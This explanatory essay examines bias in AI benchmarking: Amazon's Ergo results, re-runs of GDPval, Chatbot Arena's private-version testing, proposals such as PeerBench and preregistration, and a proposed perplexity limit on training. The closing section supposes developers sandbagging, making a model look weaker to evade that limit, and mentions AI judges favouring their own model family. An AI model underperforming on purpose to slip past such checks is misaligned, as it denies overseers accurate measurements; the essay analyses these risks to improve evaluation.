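Comparing the same models on other people's tests, as with the document parsers, can reveal a smaller bias. Amazon published enough scores for a rough check when it released Ergo, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run, in December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on three private benchmarks made from work in its own businesses and on public benchmarks. The table shows Amazon's three tests first, then four public coding tests.

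| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality (Amazon) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |

On AI SWE, Amazon's main software engineering test, Ergo trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by almost 20 points. But Amazon was mainly marketing Ergo as an open-weights model, and it listed Opus only "for reference". Among the open-weights models in Amazon's comparison, Ergo came first on all three of Amazon's tests but on only one of nine public tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on the other eight. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so losing to Claude probably hurts Amazon less than losing to Kimi would.

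This pattern suggests that Amazon's tests suit Ergo better than they suit Kimi. Amazon ran both models on all seven tests in the table, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks or the grading than from who ran the models. Amazon kept the test data out of Ergo's training, but it could have trained the model on similar work. Such training would really help customers whose work resembles Amazon's, but would be of little use to anyone else.

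The comparison with Opus is less clear. Ergo beat Opus on DeepSWE but lost heavily on ProgramBench. Its results against Opus on Amazon's tests fall between those two, so Amazon's tests don't seem to favour Ergo against every competitor.

A developer can also gain from a low first score. Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models improved steadily on GDPval, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it announced that the model matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's earlier loss to a rival made this claim more believable, because readers knew the company had not designed a test it was sure to win.

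This doesn't mean that OpenAI planned to lose. Publishing a defeat hurts a developer because competitors can quote it in their advertising. Developers published these tests when they could have withheld them, which is evidence against the worst fears about selective publication. It is weaker evidence about how often other authors withhold a test after seeing the results.

### Running other people's tests

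A third party, Artificial Analysis, runs its own version of GDPval, and this removes some of the benchmark author's control. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works in the same harness, Stirrup, with access to a command line and the web. AI judges then compare two models' work without being told which model produced which.

OpenAI's GDPval compared each model with a human professional. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which compares models with one another. Its scores can therefore show which of two models is better, but not how close either is to a professional.

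The results are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model will win:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

The table uses Artificial Analysis's rankings from March, April and June, and its ranking for version 2.1. Artificial Analysis has revised the test and its scale, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

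| 2026 | First place | Best model from another developer | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4, 1667 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1633 | 55% |
| April | GPT-5.5, 1777 | Claude Opus 4.7, 1753 | 53% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8, 1890 | GPT-5.5, 1769 | 67% |
| Late in the year | Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 | Meta's Muse Wonder Full, 1857 | 51% |

OpenAI and Anthropic each led twice. In the latest ranking, nine of the top 15 entries are Claude models and none is from OpenAI. If OpenAI's choice of tasks helps its own models, it hasn't helped enough to keep them near the top. The re-run doesn't directly confirm OpenAI's launch ranking, though, because these are all newer models.

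Two runs of the same benchmark can disagree. Amazon ran version 1.0 of Artificial Analysis's GDPval test itself and, like Artificial Analysis, found that Claude Opus 5.5 did best. But Claude Fable 5.2 came tenth of the 13 models in Amazon's run, behind Ergo. Artificial Analysis rates Fable 5.2 only 36 points below Opus, so Fable should win about 45% of comparisons between the two. Amazon used an older version and a different kind of score, and may have used different settings, so readers can't tell which difference changed Fable's result.

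Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the firm's methods, is more explicit about another test, GDP.pdf. Surge AI, which supplies training data, wrote this set of questions about long professional documents. Surge sends each document as a PDF to the model's developer, whose software processes it. Artificial Analysis instead extracts the text itself and sends the same version to every model, with page images if the model can read them. The firm argues that the developers' document features would add differences that don't come from the models.

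The two also use different judges. Surge uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so Artificial Analysis warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. If a model kept its rank under both methods, its result would look reliable, but if its rank dropped, someone would have to change the documents and the judge one at a time to find the cause.

Independent testing doesn't necessarily remove a judge model's preference for models from its own family. GPT-5.6 Luna is the only judge for GDP.pdf, although Artificial Analysis hides the name of the model being graded. For AA-Briefcase, its own test of office work, the firm uses panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce this bias. But only one judge from the panel decides each verdict, so the others can't outvote a biased one.

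An outsider who re-runs a benchmark also keeps its author's choice of subject. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that choosing tasks by share of GDP or from a government list of occupations is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few highly profitable fields. Its benchmark covers areas such as chip design and quantitative trading and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The forecast may be wrong, but someone who shares it would not get a suitable ranking from GDPval, even if an outsider ran it carefully.

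Re-running GDPval also doesn't change what OpenAI already knows about the test. OpenAI has 1,100 unpublished GDPval tasks, along with the professionals' finished work. It could use them to improve its models on this kind of task, but there is no public evidence that it has. FrontierMath includes some problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have, but GDPval has no comparable set because OpenAI commissioned all of it.

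Any developer can also train on the 220 public tasks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test items more weight in its overall index "to prevent gaming". In October it announced a new version that dropped GDPval and based 60% of the index on private tests or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Other companies wrote some of these tests and gave Artificial Analysis access to them. For example, Cognition provided 132 coding tasks and Zapier provided 657 office-software tasks. Artificial Analysis can run these tasks with its own settings, but other outsiders can't check its results.

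## Chatbot Arena: an outside ranking with developers as customers

Artificial Analysis runs tests that other companies wrote. Chatbot Arena gives developers a smaller role, because its users write the questions and judge the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It sells no AI models, but the developers it ranks are among its customers.

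### From votes to scores

A user types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the models were anonymous at the time.

Arena calls each of these contests a battle and turns the results into scores with a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model. The method finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes:

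chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, A should beat B 75% of the time, and B should beat C 67% of the time. The method also predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if Arena has never paired them. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without pairing each one with every other. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings for GDPval, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles.

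Under this system, no developer chooses the questions or grades the answers, and there is no answer key to leak. But Arena decides which models users see, how often they see them and which scores it publishes.

### Twenty-seven private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined those decisions using records of about 2 million battles. The audit covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

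They found that some developers were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once under code names. The developer saw every score, but the public saw only the score of the version it chose to release. In a sample of 5,800 battles from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta, all tested in one month shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for images. Google had ten on the main ranking, the start-up Reka had one and university labs had none. OpenAI later tested GPT-5 under the name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

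The study also has a conflict of interest, because eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began investigating because Arena seemed to show users a Cohere model less often than the large companies' models.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the findings but not the count of 27. It argued that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had tested none before their investigation and entered its versions to measure the effect.

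The two sides also disagree about whether developers knew the rules. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy, while LMArena points to rules it published in March 2024. But LMArena also promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

### How luck raises the best score

Suppose Alder has ten versions of a model, all equally good, and each deserves a score of 1,200. If each version's opponents are about as strong and there are no ties, the standard error of its measured score is roughly:

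standard error = 347 ÷ √(number of votes)

With 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's rules, the standard error is about 11 points. If Alder enters one version, its score is as likely to be too low as too high. If Alder enters all ten and publishes only the best result, it can expect a score of about 1,217. The table shows the average gain from luck alone.

| Equally good versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
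|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |

A 22-point advantage raises a model's expected share of wins against an otherwise equal opponent only from 50% to 53%, but it can move the model up several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

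LMArena replied that both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it enters several versions and publishes the highest score.

The size of the advantage is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues also simulated the strategy, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate looks more realistic when the versions are equally good.

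Arena also argues that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Suppose the score of Alder's best version out of 27 is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the expected error falls to about 7 points. But Alder will probably advertise its rank at launch, when the error is largest.

### The Llama 4 episode

New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be luck, but voters may also have preferred one version's answers.

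Arena considers it good if its votes help developers find their best model. The public benefits only if developers release the version voters liked and voters' preferences match what customers need.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. A 404 Media article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, points to a likely reason: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. People had voted on that version's answers, so their votes were little evidence of how good the released model was.

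### Who gets the users' questions

Developers also get data from Arena that they can use to improve their models. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every request users send to that model. At the time of the study, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data from its battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. LMArena complained that the researchers had undercounted open models, and put their share at 40.9%. But the paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as open.

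Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of all battles, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. This policy is sensible for a free chat service, but it gives the leading developers more data they can use to stay ahead.

The data can help because users' questions repeat. Of the requests sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same length of time, with different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

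| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly. So the extra training seems to have made the model better at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask, without adding to its general knowledge.

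LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions graded by an AI judge, in this case GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation is across ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained on this type of question. The experiment is good evidence that the data are valuable, but it doesn't reliably show how many Arena points a model would gain from them.

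Arena's choice of which models to retire can also affect the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It was somewhat more likely to drop open models. Meanwhile, the questions changed. Russian requests grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that is good at Russian can't gain from this change. Arena adjusts its calculations for how often it shows each model, but the adjustment can't replace the missing votes on questions the model never answered.

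### The rules Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version a developer tests and to limit the number tested at once, for example to three. Arena did neither. Under its rules of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version before the test ends.

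Arena did make smaller changes. It now publishes a list of retired models. If it tested a model anonymously, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This labeling goes further than its original promise, which covered only cases with more than ten versions tested in parallel, but Arena no longer specifies in its rules how many new votes are enough.

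Another rule addresses the problem with Llama 4. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.

These changes should correct much of the error from luck and make it harder to enter one model and release another. They do less to stop a developer from trying 27 versions and releasing the one that best suits Arena's voters. Arena also still shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models, so a company that tests more versions can collect more data.

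### Developers as paying customers

Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling evaluations. Income from those sales therefore can't explain the disparities they found. They suggest the unequal treatment may have developed gradually through concessions to large developers. Arena relied on those companies for early access to the new models its users wanted to try, so it had a reason to accommodate them even when it was a university project.

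When the researchers announced the company, LMArena promised that its leaderboard would never favour any developer. It had not fully worked out how to make money, but it expected AI companies to want its services. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users.

Arena's annualized sales grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena reported that its users had cast more than 82 million votes by then. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The investors named in HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) include the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, but none of the leading AI developers.

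Arena has many competing customers, whereas OpenAI alone paid for the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath and had special access to them. If Arena favoured one customer, it would risk losing the others. A more likely danger is that its rules come to suit large customers as a group and disadvantage universities and small developers that buy little or nothing.

Arena may have a financial interest in the dispute over private versions. The research firm Sacra reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and requests they use. If Arena charges for private versions in this way, a developer that tests 27 of them pays much more than one that tests three, and the limit that Singh and colleagues proposed would reduce Arena's revenue.

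LMArena has promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and to offer flexible pricing to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. It also publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check how it turns votes into scores. But it publishes scores only for models that the public can use, and readers can't tell from those scores how many other versions a developer tried first.

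## Preregistration, outside custody and disclosure: the proposed rules

Arena's promises of equal treatment are one company's own rules, which it can change. Researchers have proposed stricter rules for all benchmark authors. Preregistration means publishing a test's design and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. Outside custody means that someone other than the developer holds the questions, and disclosure means telling readers what the author stands to gain.

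### PeerBench: a supervised exam for models

*Benchmarking is Broken* compares AI testing with the SAT, a US college admission test whose candidates don't write the questions or grade their own answers. The researchers built a prototype, PeerBench, to show how a similar exam for AI models could work.

A contributor writes a set of questions and a program that scores the answers. PeerBench then records a hash, a short code computed from those files. Changing a single letter would change the hash, but nobody can work out the questions from it. The contributor therefore can't secretly drop questions that a favoured model fails. Each registered model answers the test once, and at least three randomly assigned reviewers look at small samples of it and rate it from −1 to 2. The rating helps to decide how much the test counts:

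weight = 0.7 × average rating + 0.3 × contributor's reputation

Reputation grows with the quality of a contributor's earlier tests and counts for at most 2 in this formula. A negative weight becomes zero. A model's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on all the tests.

Suppose that PeerBench has three tests, and that a friend of the fictional company Alder wrote the third to suit Alder's model.

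| Test | Rating | Reputation | Weight | Alder's model | Birch's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 65% | 70% |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 95% | 60% |

Alder leads by 69.5% to 67.7%, even though the biased test has the lowest weight. If the reviewers notice the bias and rate the test −1, its weight falls to zero and Birch leads by 70.0% to 61.9%. The ranking depends on whether reviewers can spot a bias from a small sample.

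PeerBench eventually retires every test and publishes the questions, the models' answers and the reviews. In the full design, contributors also pay a deposit, which they lose if someone catches them cheating.

The hash doesn't show what happened before the contributor submitted the test. Alder's friend could write ten tests, try them all on both models, and submit the one that Alder wins. Contributors could also pass their questions to a developer.

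According to *Benchmarking is Broken*, the fairest comparison would use secret questions written before a model's release, give them to every model at the same time, and never reuse them. The paper's prototype, PeerBench, relaxes these conditions so that it can score new models immediately. A new model may therefore face questions that its developer saw when PeerBench tested an older one. The researchers expect this advantage to disappear as PeerBench retires old tests. Theirs is a position paper that argues for PeerBench without reporting a trial of whether it makes rankings fairer.

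### Which parts to keep secret

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, would keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring method. The design is the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, plus the evidence that its scores reflect that skill.

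The SAT works roughly this way. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST, the US standards agency, tests companies' face recognition software on images the companies never see, and publishes its protocols and results.

The main argument for secrecy is contamination. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older solutions. Truong and colleagues also draw on an economic model in which people who don't know how an examiner will weight different skills spread their effort across all of them instead of concentrating on one.

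That theory assumes that one party writes the benchmark and another is tested on it. When the benchmark's developer also enters a model, as with FACTS and CursorBench, secrecy may hide the test only from the developer's competitors.

Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring rules. They define the rules as part of the private content, but elsewhere list scoring criteria among the things a benchmark's author should publish. Hiding the rule makes it harder for developers to tune their models to it, but the author could then compare several rules and keep the one that puts its own model first, as Alder could in the lease example. As a compromise, the author could use PeerBench's hash to commit to a secret scoring rule before the test and reveal it afterwards.

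An outside organization that keeps the tests can have its own conflict of interest. Scale AI runs private rankings called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the data it sells may resemble the tasks in its tests, which would help its customers' models.

### What a benchmark author would register

Preregistration limits an author's freedom to choose methods after seeing the results. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models are equally good, and Alder can defend five ways of calculating the headline score. If the five results were independent, Alder's model would lead on at least one 31 times out of 32. Real scores are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but it is still higher than the one in two Alder would have if it had chosen a single method in advance.

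A full plan for a benchmark would cover at least these decisions:

| Decision | What the author fixes in advance | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Where questions come from, how many, and the grounds for removing one | Only with access to the rejected questions |
| Filter models | Which models, and how many must fail a question | Yes, with the full pool of questions and the models' answers |
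| Judge | The model version, its instructions, and how to settle disagreements | Yes, by grading the saved answers again |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, time limits and computing resources | Yes, if the author publishes the code |
| Effort settings | The same effort or the same budget for every model | Partly, by re-running models that are still available |
| Entrants | Which developers, and a cut-off date for new models | Yes, by comparing the plan with the ranking |
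| Analysis | The headline score, the weights and what counts as a tie | Yes, with the results for each question |
| Publication | A date for the results, whoever wins | Yes, but only for tests that the author registered |

Several of these checks need data that authors often keep private. A custodian could hold the rejected questions and let an auditor compare them with the plan. The author should also state in the plan how flawed questions will be handled, for example by having reviewers check every question without knowing which models got it wrong. Under that rule, Alder could not have gained its lead by reviewing only the questions its own model failed.

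The biggest gap is that an author can run the test before registering it. Alder could spend a month trying versions of its lease test, choose the version on which its own model does best, and publish a plan for it as if it had seen no results. To prevent this, the author could register the rules before anyone writes the questions and let a custodian choose which questions to use. Limiting the test to models released after registration would help less, because Alder can try its own unreleased model at any time.

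### The evidence from medicine

Medicine has much more evidence on both sponsorship and registration. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined the findings of 75 papers on drug and device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

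Standard quality checks didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as the others, and they were better at hiding who received which treatment. The bias may come from choices that these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides which skill its benchmark will test. Preregistration would record when the developer made that choice, but it wouldn't make the choice fairer.

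The best-known evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), in which Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

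The later trials had to register a main outcome in advance. Twelve of them found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which researchers without a registered plan could have presented as the main result. But other things also changed between the two periods Kaplan and Irvin compared. Ordinary heart care improved, for example, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but how much is unknown.

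Medical trials and AI benchmarks differ in ways that weaken the comparison. A heart trial takes years, so its results don't exist when the researchers register it. A benchmark can produce results in an afternoon, so a developer could see them before registering the plan. Many medical trials must be registered by law, and leading journals refuse to publish unregistered ones, whereas an AI developer can announce its scores in a blog post. Models also change much faster than drugs, so a plan that names the models in January may compare outdated ones by June.

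But outsiders can re-run a public benchmark far more easily than a trial, so registration matters most for decisions a re-run can't reveal, such as which questions the developer chose to discard and which tests it chose to leave unpublished.

### Two companies that disclosed their interests

Two papers from 2026 show what disclosure can and can't do. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) is a benchmark of office work written by three employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. They tested 11 systems from other companies on 128 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases, and left out Iterate's own products.

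The paper says this is "not a remedy". Iterate built the benchmark to check its own systems before release, so the tasks may suit products that resemble Iterate's. The paper also discloses that Iterate paid the full $245.99 to run the models and accepted no free credits from the companies whose models it tested. None of those companies had a chance to reply before publication.

Stenstrom and colleagues also disclose when they set their requirements for hosting services. They ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models through three services, and it scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. They finished the requirements only after the first two runs. The third service met them before its run began, and its score went into the ranking. The researchers had a good reason for the requirements, because one of the rejected services accepted only four images per request and some tasks needed thirteen. But readers should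 know that the requirements came after two low scores, and they know this only because the paper gives the dates.

The questions are private, so nobody outside Iterate can check them. Stenstrom and colleagues accept that such a collection is "unfalsifiable by the reader". Outsiders can't repeat the third Qwen run either, because the researchers withheld the name of the hosting service. They did so because its terms forbid benchmarking.

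The other company, Slashy, makes an email program with built-in AI. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) ranks 18 models by how much padded and repetitive prose they produced on 112 writing tasks. The researchers, all from Slashy, disclose that the company sells a product in one of the four areas tested and buys models from other companies. Slashy has less to gain from a particular winner than a developer ranking its own model does.

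The paper states that the study was not preregistered. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the public code arrived in a single batch, so no one can tell from its history whether they chose the weights before or after seeing the results.

However, Roongta and colleagues published all 19,928 pieces of writing along with the prompts and scoring code, so readers can test the weights themselves. The researchers tried 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large came last in 97% of them, and Kimi K2.6 came first in 58%, but none reproduced the full published order. Readers can reasonably trust Mistral's last place and ignore small differences in the middle. The researchers also report that their ranking disagrees with the one on Slashy's website, which includes visitors' votes. The website ranks Gemini 3.5 Flash as the worst offender, while the paper puts it tenth from the bottom.

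Both papers are unusually frank, but SlopBench's disclosures are more useful because readers who suspect the weights can change them and see what happens. Readers who suspect Iterate's questions can only decide whether to trust the company.

Disclosure might also make reviewers more careful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a review process at the research institute RAND in which reviewers read the authors' statement of interests, then looked for features of the method that could favour those interests. The paper cites research suggesting that such statements sharpen reviewers' scrutiny. But a randomised trial at a medical journal (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) found that showing reviewers the authors' disclosures made no significant difference to their ratings. RAND's specific questions may work better than a statement alone, but the trial didn't test them.

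### What standards and laws require

The most relevant US guidance is NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It is voluntary, so it can't require a benchmark author to be independent. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft's nine practices but objects that they assume internal or voluntary testing. The group wants NIST to explain how the practices apply when a test result decides whether a product is certified, because the evaluator's independence then becomes critical.

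NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published best practices in July, but they don't cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations. They therefore omit the choices of which skill to test and what questions to ask, which gave Alder much of its influence over the result.

NIST also offers a form of outside custody. In July 2026, it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen and scores them all the same way (NIST, 2026). The programme will initially focus on models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST sells no models, so it has no product to favour. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away.

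The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on independence. Developers of the most capable models who sign it are expected to use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find any. But signing is voluntary, and this part of the code covers severe risks, such as help with making weapons, not the comparisons in a product launch.

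No US or EU law appears to require an independent author or tester for those comparisons. Laws against misleading advertising apply to them, but are poorly suited to challenging a ranking in which every number is true.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies be required to fund independent evaluations without choosing the evaluator. If Alder pays into a common fund and a regulator assigns the tester, the tester has less reason to please Alder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators who work inside AI companies so that they don't grow too close to the company. It also warns that giving a developer too much control over the evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. Both papers are mainly about evaluating risks, but their recommendations could also apply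 to outside tests of capability.

### Objections to the rules

The cost of outside testing varies greatly. Iterate spent less than $250 to run 11 systems, but expert grading like GDPval's costs far more. A secret test also needs a constant supply of new questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* suggests that an existing neutral body, such as NIST or the industry consortium MLCommons, could run the exams and pay for them with modest fees and public funding.

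Checking only a sample would be cheaper. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers test their own models and that an outsider re-run 2% of the results, including at least one from every organisation in each cycle. A 2% sample can cover every organisation only if they submit an average of at least 50 results each. If 40 organisations submit ten results each, 2% is only eight re-runs, which leaves at least 32 organisations unchecked. Like other re-runs, they would catch misreported scores but not a biased test.

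Private questions don't stay private for long, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers, where the developer can record them. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the questions regularly or limiting how often anyone uses them. Regular replacement makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's, and it requires the discipline to keep some questions in reserve. Iterate used its whole reserve of unused questions on its first published ranking. It then found that four of its seven groups of tasks had become too easy to separate the best systems, but it had no fresh questions left to confirm this.

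Another objection is that few people outside the developers have the expertise to write good tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One needed repeated group discussions with mental health experts to agree on what counts as harm, and found these "extremely hard to organize". But developers often hire this expertise from outside, as OpenAI did when it paid doctors to write HealthBench's rubrics. An independent body could hire the same people if it had the money. It would find it harder to match developers' knowledge of how customers use their products, so it might still need developers to suggest tasks.

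Strict rules could also reduce the number of public tests, because a company that had to give up control of its benchmark might keep it internal. The industry participants in these interviews already relied on internal evaluations for important decisions, and one thought companies often published safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Five interviews can't show how common these views are, but the risk is real. HealthBench and SlopBench are useful to other researchers even if nobody trusts their authors' rankings. The rules could therefore apply only to the claims a company makes about its model's ranking. Alder could publish any benchmark it liked, but would need a registered plan and an outside tester before it advertised its model as the best.

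### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In November 2026 a dispute began over perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The measure might therefore restrict the companies it compares.

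The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, or word fragment. Its loss on a token is lower when it gave the actual one a higher probability:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^(average loss)

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had an average loss of about 0.99, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain loss level until they reach a milestone in monitoring their models' behaviour.

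In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress and thanked OpenAI for publishing information that could help its competitors.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. He pointed out that each developer measures perplexity on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so the same model could get a different perplexity at each company.

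A limit would also give developers a motive to sandbag, since they could continue training a model that looked weak enough. Alder could make its model look weaker by choosing code that is hard to predict. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, but outsiders can't inspect either company's code.

Using the same text for everyone would remove that choice, but the companies would also have to agree on a unit. Suppose Alder's model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and Birch's splits it into 125 tokens with an average loss of 0.8. Both have a total loss of 100, so they predict the passage equally well, but Birch's model looks better because its average is lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same score.

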